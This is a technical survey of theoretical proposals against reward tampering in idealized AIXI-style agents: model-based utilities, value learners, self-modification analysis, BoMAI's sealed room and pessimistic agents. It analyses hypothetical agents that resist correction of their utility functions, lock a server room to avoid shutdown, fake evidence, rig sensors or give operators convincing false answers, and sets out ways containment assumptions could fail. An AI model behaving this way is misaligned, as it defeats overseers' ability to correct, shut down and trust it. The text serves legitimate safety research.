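AIXI has a reason to tamper with its reward because its utility is a number it receives from the environment. One remedy is to replace the reward with a utility function that the agent itself applies to the futures it predicts. Whether this removes the reason to tamper depends on the function's input.

### Scoring the history

The smallest change keeps AIXI's hypotheses and planning and replaces only the sum of rewards. In the version that Wyeth and Hutter published in December 2025, the agent maximizes the expected value of a function $u(a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots)$ of its complete history, and the percepts need not contain rewards. The function has to be continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly. Otherwise there may be no best plan. For example, suppose the agent gets utility only once, when it first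 presses a button, and pressing at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$. Waiting one more step always gives the agent more utility, but it gets none if it never presses the button.

Such a function still takes only percepts and actions as input. In *Save the princess*, a forum post about giving AIXI a utility function, hypothetical designers write down what they expect the agent to observe when it rescues a princess. The agent is much more likely to get those observations by playing Super Mario, which is the same problem the goal-seeking agent has.

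Since the history also records actions, designers could give low utility to histories in which the agent tampers. Mennen (2012) objects in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that the agent would exploit any flaw in such a rule. *Save the princess* proves that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function never builds a delusion box. But the proof assumes that the designers have already identified every environment in which an action would build one, which is most of the problem.

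Mennen's alternative is to let utility depend on the program that generates the percepts. In AIXI's action rule, the reward bracket can move inside the sum over programs, where a utility function can replace it:

$$\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=e_1..e_m} u(q,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Two programs that print the same percepts can now have different utilities. The designers could assign 1 to a program in which the robot climbs the mountain and 0 to one in which it rigs the altimeter.

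*Save the princess* shows that the two kinds of utility function have the same expressive power, so this allows no behaviour that a utility over histories could not also produce. A utility over programs converts into one over histories by averaging the utilities of the programs that fit a history, weighted by their current probabilities. If an altimeter reading is accurate with probability 0.7, the history gets a utility of 0.7. If the history includes an action that rigged the altimeter, the programs in which the reading is accurate lose nearly all their weight and the utility falls to almost 0. A utility over histories can therefore resist false percepts, but only if it depends on an estimate of what is probably happening in the world, which a rule that just checks the altimeter reading lacks.

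### Scoring a model of the world

Model-based utility functions, which Hibbard proposed in response to the delusion box, carry out this inference explicitly. The agent first finds the most probable program given its history $h$, and then scores what happens inside that program:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\lambda(h))\;u_{\lambda(h)}(h,z).$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of program $q$, and $z$ is a possible history of the program's internal states. Observations affect the utility only as evidence about those states.

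In one of Hibbard's examples, the hidden state is a switch that is either on or off. The switch moves to a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent normally observes the position, but it can overwrite this observation with any value, so it has a small delusion box. It gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess from the previous step matches the switch's real position.

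The agent leaves the box alone because watching the switch gives it more utility than overwriting its observations. An agent that watches the switch guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, so its average utility is $(3+0.5)/4=0.875$. An agent that keeps overwriting its observations is right only half the time, which gives 0.5. Making every observation agree with its guess would not raise its utility, because the utility function compares the guess with the switch in the model.

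The agent first has to learn that the switch and the observation are distinct. Hibbard gives it a training period for this, with a separate utility function. If the agent overwrites the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value returns, so something other than the observation must have been storing it.

The agent avoids the box here because it needs information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict the switch forever without looking, and would gain no extra utility from observing it. The agent would gain none from deluding itself either, but it might do so by accident. Hibbard also acknowledges that he has two worked examples and no proof for a broad class of agents.

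In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) argues from introspection for replacing reward with a utility function. He predicts from his model of the world that becoming a meth addict would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, so he avoids it. The approach requires an accurate model, but he thinks agents without one have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

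### Would the agent keep its utility function?

Addiction changes what a person values, which is a different danger from false observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same danger in agents by letting each action include a choice of the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a certain command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

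Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current function and assumes it will keep acting as it does now. A realistic agent also uses its current function, but it predicts how its modified self would behave.

Suppose good chess is worth 0.6 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that after the change the program would play carelessly, which is worth 0.1 per step by the original function. The current move is good either way.

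| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues proved the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, making the replacement is optimal, and afterwards every chess move is as good as any other. The agent may then care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only changes that leave its future selves acting optimally by the original utility function. Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of the ignorant agent. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties.

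Designers of a realistic agent therefore don't need to punish self-modification, but they must get the utility function right the first time, because the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also remove its ability to learn new values or to explore, if that ability lowers its expected utility under its current utility function.

None of this protects the percepts from tampering. In the chess example, the original utility function is "the latest reward", and according to a footnote, a realistic agent might still alter the chess program so that it sends high rewards. If AIXI could edit itself, it would likewise have good reason to preserve a utility function based on maximizing the reward signal, and that function would still give it a reason to tamper with the signal.

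### Learning what to value

Writing down a utility function for a goal such as making humans happy may be too difficult. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that start out uncertain about their utility function and learn it. As Hibbard describes the proposal, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on what it has observed. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

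$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h).$$

The designers supply $P(u\mid h)$, which determines what counts as evidence about the right utility function. The agent scores each future history with the beliefs it would have after that history. *Value learners and wireheading*, another forum post, explains why this is necessary with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. Suppose the drone knows that one of two people ordered the sandwich, with equal probability, and it can ask which. If it scored histories with its current beliefs, delivering to either person would be worth 0.5 whatever answer it heard, so it would have no reason to ask. When it uses the beliefs it would have after hearing the answer, asking first and then delivering correctly is worth 1.

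But an agent that scores the future with later beliefs has a reason to influence those beliefs. If the drone could fake a message from whichever customer lives nearer, it would avoid a long flight. The post argues that wireheading "in the traditional sense" is impossible here, because the rule for updating is a mathematical function that no physical action can alter. Although the rule is fixed, the drone can still feed it false evidence, unless the designers wrote the rule to discount messages the drone sent to itself.

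In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studies agents that manipulate how they acquire values. He concludes that the problem has a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but that nobody yet knew of general agents with the required features.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter built on Armstrong's work to design a value learner that uses ordinary rewards. Their agent, which they call a value reinforcement learner, is set in the same chess model with a judge and a self-delusion function. It treats the reward $r$ it receives as evidence about the judge's utility function.

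The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$ when the world is in state $s$, allowing for any rigged sensors. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the judge's true utility function. From $C$ it can also calculate $C(r\mid s)$, the probability that the judge really values state $s$ at $r$. The value of an action is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}u(s)\sum_{r}C(u\mid s,r)\,B(r\mid s).$$

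Replacing reward with a utility function does not by itself change what the agent maximizes. After receiving $r$ in state $s$, the agent keeps only the utility functions with $u(s)=r$. Their average value at $s$ is therefore $r$, so $V(a)$, the value of action $a$, is still the expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with an agent that can either keep a chess game neutral or lose it. The agent assigns probability $2/3$ to a utility function that values losing at $-1$, and $1/3$ to one that values it at $+1$. Both value a neutral game at 0. The agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. Only the second function fits this evidence, so the agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for keeping the game neutral.

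Their solution is to restrict the agent to actions for which $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward and every state that might result. In the rigged loss, the agent is certain to receive a 1 but gives only a $1/3$ chance that the judge values losing at 1. The two numbers disagree, so the rule excludes this action. An honest loss is allowed, but it is worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, and the agent keeps the game neutral. For all allowed actions the value reduces to

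$$V(a)=\sum_{u}C(u)\sum_{s}u(s)\,B(s\mid a),$$

which no longer contains the reward.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't choose an action because it expects that action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk. You should learn that there is milk in the fridge by seeing it, not by deciding to open the door. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, or find the part of the agent's memory that represents a rigged sensor. The rule does allow a sensor rigged to always report 0 in a neutral game, where the agent expected 0 anyway, but the agent gains nothing from it.

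An experiment also tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor conditions. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of the reward, always report $-3$, or always report $3$. There were seven possible rewards, from $-3$ to $3$, and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at $3$. The restricted agent worked out $C$ from two states where it knew the sensor was honest, and under most settings its allowed actions led only to states with an honest sensor.

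This was an easy test because each agent acted once and could go straight to any state. The experimenters also built $B$ from the same ten utility functions that the agent used to interpret its rewards, so $B$ and $C$ could match exactly in the honest states. A version of AIXI would need universal priors for both, and Everitt and Hutter don't know whether two such priors would be consistent enough.

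Another problem is that the state of the world includes the state of the sensor, so "the sensor reports 1" is a possible goal about the world. A utility function that values this fits every reward the agent ever receives, even after tampering. This is the proximal hypothesis restated as a theory of what the judge wants. Everitt and Hutter warn that such functions could make the agent tamper directly, though their prior weight may be too small to matter.

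### Using the current reward function

Designers may want to correct the software that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines a method called current-reward-function optimization, and traces it to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. At step $k$, the agent predicts future states $S_t$ and scores them with the reward function it has now, $\Theta_k$, instead of the one it will have later, $\Theta_t$:

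$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\text{becomes}\quad\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Rewriting the software no longer raises the total. The paper illustrates this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The software mistakenly rewards rocks, but if the agent passes the user, the user corrects it to reward only diamonds. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between $-1$ and $+1$. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to $+1$ and collects both rocks and diamonds.

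An agent that uses its current reward function can behave in two ways, depending on how it predicts its own future actions. If it predicts them realistically, it foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user. If it plans as though its present goal will guide all its later actions, a correction makes no difference to its plans, so it doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The indifference that put the ignorant agent at risk of damaging itself is useful here because it lets people correct the agent, but it also means that the agent won't protect its reward function from accidents.

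These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

The method doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the reward function's input. In the example of the magic box and the camera, an agent that scores the future with the current digit-reading program has no reason to rewrite that program to return 1 for every image. But the program already returns 1 for a picture of a 1, so the agent still has a reason to hold a paper with a 1 on it up to the camera.

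One remedy in the same paper is Hibbard's idea of calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly even if their format changes. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$, while its successor represents the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. An unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

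### Finding the right objects in the model

A utility function about the world has to identify the things it is about. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designers would describe John Smith with text, images and recordings, and the agent would look for something in its model that fits the description. If nothing does, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that this method won't work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

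AIXI's hypotheses are programs that can describe arbitrary environments. One program might simulate atoms, another might have people as its basic units, and a third might predict the camera images without containing anything that corresponds to a person. Mennen's utility function would have to identify everything that happens in each of these programs and score how desirable it is. Everitt and Hutter call this ontology identification, one of the open problems they take from Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*.

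Designers could give a neutral utility to every program in which the utility function doesn't recognize John Smith, but the agent would then ignore those programs when choosing actions. Suppose the function recognizes him only in programs with 10% of the total weight. The neutral utility is the same for every action, so it cancels out when the agent compares actions, and the agent behaves as if the 10% were certain. It would choose an action that slightly improves his health in those programs even if the same action killed the real John Smith in the other 90%.

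More evidence may not help if the world is too complex for any of the agent's programs to describe exactly, a case raised by a commenter on *Save the princess*. Programs then gain weight by predicting percepts well, and nothing favours those that accurately represent what the designers care about. AIXI avoids this difficulty because its reward is one of the percepts it learns to predict. Wyeth says in a note on the December 2025 work, *AIXI with general utility functions*, that the paper doesn't directly address how to write a safe and useful utility function, and doubts that doing so is easy.

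### Resources without a signal to guard

If the designers succeed, the agent values John Smith's actual health, so faking a medical report is worthless to it. But Omohundro's argument still applies, because the agent can do more for his health if it stays switched on and has more resources.

Hibbard's agent with the switch illustrates how valuable such resources might be. It averages 0.875 utility per step because it can't foresee the random moves, but it would average 1 if it could build an instrument that revealed them in advance. With a million steps left, it would gain from building the instrument even if up to 125,000 of those steps yielded no utility. Hibbard himself suggests that model-based utility functions may motivate agents to improve their ability to observe the world, and that an agent may modify itself to get more computing power.

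The designers' choice of goal matters more for an agent with a utility function about the world than for a reward maximizer. A reward maximizer that controls its reward signal has the same reason to guard it whatever task it was given, and it can cancel any penalty that arrives through the signal. An agent with a utility function about the world can't cancel a penalty for harming people just by changing what its sensors report. If the function includes such a penalty and the agent recognizes people correctly, taking their electricity may lose it more utility than it gains. If the function covers only John Smith, the agent will treat other people's electricity as a resource for keeping him healthy. If the agent is realistic, it will also resist when the designers try to add everyone else to the function.

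## Short horizons and worst-case planning

An agent can also be designed to have no reason to seize control of its reward signal, even though it still has one. Cohen and Hutter helped design two idealized agents of this kind. Like AIXI, both maximize a reward they receive from outside and consider a vast range of hypotheses. BoMAI counts only the reward from the current episode, while the pessimistic agent plans for the worst plausible case instead of the average one. In 2022 Cohen and colleagues listed short-sightedness and risk aversion among the known approaches to the problem, though they had concerns about both.

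### An agent that plans for one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* introduced BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) in 2020. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts at most $m$ steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

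At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the single most probable hypothesis given its history, then chooses the actions that maximize expected reward in that episode under that hypothesis. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has entered all of the episode's rewards. Gaining power in the outside world, such as by taking over a power station, would therefore not increase the reward BoMAI is maximizing.

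A short horizon alone would not achieve this. It gives an agent less reason to build defences that take many resources, but the agent with the delusion box had reason to tamper even if it looked only one step ahead. BoMAI's safety comes from keeping the door locked for as long as the agent's horizon lasts. In principle, an episode of a million steps would work just as well, as long as nothing left the room before it ended.

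The proposed room is a glass box inside layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with sensors that trigger explosives if the pressure rises.

### The memory cell

BoMAI plans using its beliefs, so the locked door removes the incentive only if the agent believes its rewards are final when the door opens. It might instead believe that its reward is whatever a memory cell in its computer holds at some later time. As with the camera, this belief fits the agent's history as well as the intended hypothesis does if nobody has ever altered the cell.

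Under the memory-cell hypothesis, the reward for an episode is whatever the cell holds afterwards, which gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world. The agent could try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that eventually puts a 1 in the cell. BoMAI still counts only the current episode's rewards, but under this hypothesis, events after the door opens can change them.

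### A prior that penalizes memory

BoMAI's designers respond by changing the prior. Each hypothesis is a Turing machine with two work tapes, one limited to $\ell$ cells and the other unlimited. During an episode, the machine reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, but can use only the limited tape. Between episodes it can use the unlimited tape but can't print anything. The prior weight of the hypothesis is proportional to

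$$\beta^{\ell},$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra cell of memory multiplies the weight by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ means a harsher penalty. In a 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues also count the machine's internal states, because doubling their number is equivalent to adding a memory cell.

A hypothesis that equates reward with the operator's number can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut. During the episode it simulates only the room, on the limited tape, and between episodes it computes what happened elsewhere. The memory-cell hypothesis has to output the reward during the episode, so it must predict what the operator will do after leaving, and the consequences, using the memory that the prior penalizes.

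Suppose tracking the room takes 1,000 cells and tracking the relevant part of the outside world takes 50 more. The table compares the two hypotheses, assuming they are otherwise equally simple. It also shows a drawback of the penalty. A cruder model of the room that uses only 900 cells starts with an advantage over the accurate one. The agent needs evidence to overcome that advantage, and each bit of evidence for the accurate model doubles its odds.

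| $\beta$ | Weight of memory-cell hypothesis relative to operator hypothesis | Evidence needed for the 1,000-cell model to catch up with the 900-cell model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 15 bits |
| 0.5 | $10^{-15}$ | 100 bits |
| 0.1 | $10^{-50}$ | 332 bits |

A harsher penalty makes the dangerous hypothesis less likely, but it also makes the agent slower to accept accurate hypotheses that need a lot of memory.

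### The theorem

The safety theorem concerns whether the agent's chosen hypothesis is "benign". A benign hypothesis must predict rewards that match some feature of the real world, and the agent's actions in an episode must not be able to influence that episode's value of the feature through the outside world. The number the operator enters is such a feature, but the number in the memory cell next month is not.

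The theorem relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that every sufficiently accurate non-benign hypothesis uses more memory during an episode than the true environment does. A hypothesis is accurate in this sense if it gives nearly the right probabilities for all future percepts, given how the agent actually behaves. It can still be wrong about the results of actions the agent never takes.

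The proof has three parts:

1. The agent's chosen hypothesis eventually becomes and stays accurate in this sense.
2. By the assumption, any accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the truth.
3. If $\beta$ is small enough, the agent very probably stops choosing hypotheses that need more memory than the truth.

For the third part, the proof combines all the hypotheses that need more memory into one rival. Suppose the truth starts with odds of more than 1,000 to 1 against this rival. The rival can keep regaining the lead forever only if it keeps outpredicting the truth by a factor of at least 1,000, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 1,000. Shrinking $\beta$ raises the starting odds without limit. Together, the three parts give

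$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P(\text{from some episode on, the chosen hypothesis is always benign})=1.$$

For any particular $\beta$, some chance of failure may remain. The theorem also gives no bound on how many episodes pass before the agent becomes safe.

BoMAI's designers offer only an informal argument about that earlier period. They expect the agent to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. But the memory-cell hypothesis also predicts zero reward after the door opens, as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. Learning about the door doesn't rule out that hypothesis, so the agent still needs the memory penalty.

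A commenter on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), which presented an earlier draft with a different prior, raised a more general objection to results of this kind. The commenter argued that the agent would eventually stop trying to corrupt its memory even without any special treatment of memory. Each time the agent acted on a false belief that corrupting its memory would bring reward, the prediction would fail and the belief would lose weight. The agent would therefore make only finitely many attempts and be safe in the limit, but one of those attempts might already have caused a disaster.

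Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that did not depend on the agent trying dangerous things and failing. The memory penalty is meant to make the agent reject the memory-cell hypothesis without testing it. That seems an improvement over trial and error, but the theorem doesn't rule out early attempts at tampering. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. If an attempt succeeded, the agent would receive the altered reward and have evidence for the hypothesis.

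### Evidence for the assumption

Modelling a room and part of the world outside plausibly takes more memory than modelling the room alone. To test a version of this idea, BoMAI's designers looked at a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple tasks for reinforcement learners. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the environment's size by the number of variables describing the task's state.

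Tasks with more variables generally had wider networks. A task with 2 variables had a network of width 20, and two tasks with 24 variables had networks of widths 400 and 1,600. The pattern held only roughly, since a task with 3 variables needed a width of only 8, and the number of variables can't explain the fourfold difference between the two largest tasks.

This is weak evidence. The networks were ones people had chosen to submit, so they may have been much larger than necessary. A network can also perform a task well without predicting everything that happens in it. Most importantly, the assumption covers every accurate hypothesis that isn't benign, including any that uses a clever shortcut, and ten typical cases are little guide to the exceptions. The designers write that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". They suggest comparing environments where one contains the other,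 which would be closer to the case of the room and the world.

### What BoMAI gives up

BoMAI relies on a human mentor to help it explore. In some episodes the mentor chooses its actions, with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn. That probability falls towards zero, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Its designers expect, but have not proved, that it will do far better than any human, because people miss much of what their observations could teach them.

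The agent also can't pursue a project for the sake of rewards in later episodes. The operator has to judge its work before leaving the room, so the agent has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. In the forum discussion, Dai gave the example of someone in the room who describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI would have an incentive to answer "no" even when the correct answer is "yes", because a "yes" would make the person leave and end the rewards.

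The designers suggest asking for a proposal in one episode and for the best objections to it in another, so that the operators gradually become better judges. The 2021 paper adds two variants:

- Two agents argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question in the same sealed room, and both lose if the door opens early.
- A single agent tries to improve the operator's predictions. It gets a better score when the operator assigns a high probability to events that later happen, and it plans as though its actions can't affect the record of what happened.

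BoMAI can still tamper with its reward inside the room by manipulating the operator. Dai worried that it might talk the operator into a world view that called for giving it maximum reward, and that the operator might then spread this view outside. Cohen judged a catastrophe unlikely because the agent would have no reason to aim for one, but the theorem doesn't cover such side effects.

So the seizure argument needs more than a reward signal and a huge class of hypotheses. The agent must also believe that controlling the outside world can raise the rewards it counts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) later proposed short-sighted optimization as a practical way to train agents not to pursue multi-step plans for gaining undeserved reward.

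### An agent that plans for the worst

The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* has no sealed room, and its horizon can be as long as its designers like. It ranks its hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a fixed share $\kappa$ of its belief. If $\kappa$ is 0.95, the agent is 95% pessimistic. It then chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case among the hypotheses $\nu$ it has kept:

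$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\ \text{kept}}\ V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward from following $\pi$ if $\nu$ is true. The probabilities determine only which hypotheses the agent keeps.

Suppose the agent with the camera has only two hypotheses left. Under the proximal hypothesis, which has a probability of 0.8, covering the camera with a picture of a 1 gives a reward of 1 per step. Under the distal hypothesis, which has a probability of 0.2, covering the camera gives only 0.1 per step because the operators are unhappy. Doing the task gives 0.6 per step under both hypotheses. The agent has 100 steps left and can use one to test what happens when it covers the camera.

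| Plan | Total if proximal | Total if distal | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task throughout | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Test once, then do what pays more | 100 | 59.5 | 91.9 | 59.5 |
| Cover the camera throughout | 100 | 10 | 82 | 10 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward runs the test. A 95% pessimistic agent does the task instead. It keeps both hypotheses, because the proximal one alone covers only 80% of its belief, and it plans for the worst case. The test might gain 40 units of reward, but that gain does not affect the worst case, in which the test loses half a unit. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because with a million steps left, the test would still lose half a unit if the distal hypothesis were true.

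If the distal hypothesis had a probability of only 0.03, the proximal hypothesis would account for 97% of the agent's belief by itself. A 95% pessimistic agent would then ignore the distal hypothesis and cover the camera, while a 99% pessimistic agent would still do the task. Pessimism therefore doesn't help if the distal hypothesis is too improbable, and small errors in the reward may slowly make it so.

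Cohen and Hutter present their version of this argument as informal and do not claim that it settles whether the agent would tamper. Their theorem uses a different hypothesis, which such errors don't weaken.

### Respecting precedent

Let $E$ be any event that has not happened yet, such as someone covering the camera. Consider a hypothesis that predicts the same percepts as the true environment until $E$ happens, and a reward of 0 forever after. Observations made before $E$ cannot change the relative weight of this hypothesis and the truth. If the agent keeps this hypothesis, any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst case of 0. The agent prefers a plan with a better worst case, and if it has none, it asks a human mentor to choose the action.

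This threat resembles the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which required the designer to specify a policy and give the threat most of the weight. In this case the designer doesn't have to describe $E$, because AIXI-like hypothesis classes already contain such threats for every event that is simple enough to compute. The threat needs only a tiny weight if the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the hypothesis.

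Let $w(\mu)$ be the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ the weight of the threatening hypothesis relative to it. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\kappa}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Suppose the mentor has acted for long enough that the true world has a weight $w(\mu)$ of 0.5, and that describing the event takes 20 extra bits, so $c_E$ is about one in a million. The agent then has to be about 99.9999995% pessimistic to guarantee that the event's probability is at most 1%. The required pessimism would be far more extreme if $w(\mu)$ were AIXI's weight for our world before seeing anything.

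A fixed level of pessimism can't prevent every new event, since each moment is new in some respect. The guarantee is strongest for events that are easy to describe, such as covering the camera, and may be useless for complicated ones. It also applies only to first occurrences. If the mentor once covered the camera during maintenance, the guarantee would no longer apply to the agent covering it, unless the designers could rely on a narrower event that had still never happened.

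### What pessimism gives up

The agent avoids testing a better way to do its job for the same reason it avoids testing tampering. In the opening toy case, action L gave 0.6 and action R gave either 0 or 1. With ten steps left, AIXI tried R because the average total was 6.32, compared with 6 for choosing L throughout. A pessimist that kept both programs would never try R on its own, because the worst-case total was 5.4.

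The mentor partly makes up for this. At each step the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true. It hands the decision to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. However, it may never learn that R is better if nobody shows it.

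A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor's behaviour. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever its level of pessimism. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor more generally, because they think people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They have not proved this, and the strongest performance guarantee known for such general environments requires exploration that rules out safe behaviour.

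The pessimistic agent shows that a reward signal and a long horizon do not by themselves lead to seizure. The argument applies only to an agent that will also risk some reward to find out whether tampering would bring more. But an agent that plans for the worst is not always restrained. Suppose that on one plausible hypothesis the operators will shut the agent down tomorrow unless it locks the door to the server room, and that on all the others locking the door is harmless. The pessimistic agent locks the door even if it considers the shutdown unlikely. A hypothesis on which locking the door brings zero reward would deter it, but the agent can no longer believe that hypothesis if the mentor has locked the door every night and the rewards have continued.

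## The boundary between agent and world

The pessimistic agent locked the server room because, on one plausible hypothesis, a shutdown would end its rewards. AIXI has more trouble forming such a hypothesis because its programs describe the world that sends it percepts, which by definition excludes AIXI's own computation.

### Where the boundary runs

The Cartesian boundary is the assumption that an agent computes outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it plans as if its policy were fixed and the environment could not overwrite it. They compare this to a video game, where the player's character can die but the game cannot change how the player thinks.

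The boundary is visible in AIXI's action rule. The programs determine the sums over percepts, and they can describe anything computable. The maxima between those sums stand for the agent's own future choices, and no program can replace them with worse ones. Suppose a program simulates a robot whose control chip melts at step 500. The program can make the robot's arm ignore every later action, but it can't represent the damage to the planner, so AIXI still plans as though it will pick the best action at step 501 and every step after that.

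AIXI cannot correct this by studying itself. Since AIXI is incomputable, none of its programs exactly simulates a machine running it. Rob Bensinger concludes in his 2014 forum post *Solomonoff Cartesianism* that no evidence could convince AIXI that it exists. Making the agent computable does not solve the problem. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. AIXItl itself needs about $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per turn, which is more than $10^{300}$ when $l$ is 1,000, so it is far too slow to be one of those programs.

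An embedded agent, whose computation is part of the world it acts in, cannot work this way. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent's models must fit inside the world they describe, and that the agent must reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change.

### Which side the reward is on

In the magic box example, the box, the camera and the wire are all part of the environment. A program can simulate them, so AIXI can plan to alter them. After the number crosses the boundary, AIXI records it in the history and uses it to predict and add up future rewards. Its programs cannot describe these later steps.

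Suppose a robot runs a close approximation of AIXI and finds the line of its own code that adds up predicted rewards. It could edit the line so that the total is always a million. But the agent evaluates the edit with the current line, by predicting the percepts that would follow and adding up the rewards in them. The edit puts no extra reward into any percept, so the agent has no reason to make it.

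The agent also has no reason to avoid the edit. After the change, every plan would get the same score and the robot might stop doing anything useful, but the agent does not foresee this because it assumes it will keep choosing well. It would allow the change if a technician offered it one unit of reward for permission. In this respect it resembles the ignorant agent that might damage itself by accident.

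| What an action might alter | Can AIXI's programs describe the change? | Does AIXI have a reason to make it? |
|---|---|---|
| The camera, the wire or the teacher's button | Yes | Yes, if it raises expected reward |
| The record of past percepts | No | No |
| The rule that adds up rewards | No | No |
| The rule that chooses future actions | No | No |

The delusion box preserves the separation between agent and environment. To the agent, the box and the inner environment are a single program that takes in actions and returns percepts. The box can change any percept before it reaches the agent, but nothing after that. This separation is also why the agents in Ring and Orseau's first model were immortal.

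People disagree about whether tampering with the reward signal requires an embedded agent. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* says it does and gives the example of an agent setting its own reward register. For AIXI, the answer depends on where the designer puts the register. If the agent reads its reward from the register at each step, the register is part of the environment and AIXI can plan to set it. If the register only holds a copy of a reward that has already arrived, AIXI gains nothing by changing it.

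### A memory that the world can rewrite

AIXI treats its history as an accurate record. A real machine stores its history in physical memory, which other things in the world can alter. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies agents that receive a complete, possibly counterfeit history from their environment at each step.

An agent that knows its own policy can detect some forgeries of its history. It works out what it would have done at each point, and if the record shows a different action, the record is false. But an environment can get around this check by letting the history grow for a while, cutting off the most recent part and changing the last remaining observation. Every action still on record is one the agent would have chosen, so the agent notices nothing.

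A reliable step counter would expose the missing steps. Orseau and Ring argue that even then, some environments can falsify a reward-seeking agent's history infinitely often, because the agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable. They expect a knowledge-seeking agent to be too unpredictable for this, but they point out a gap in that argument.

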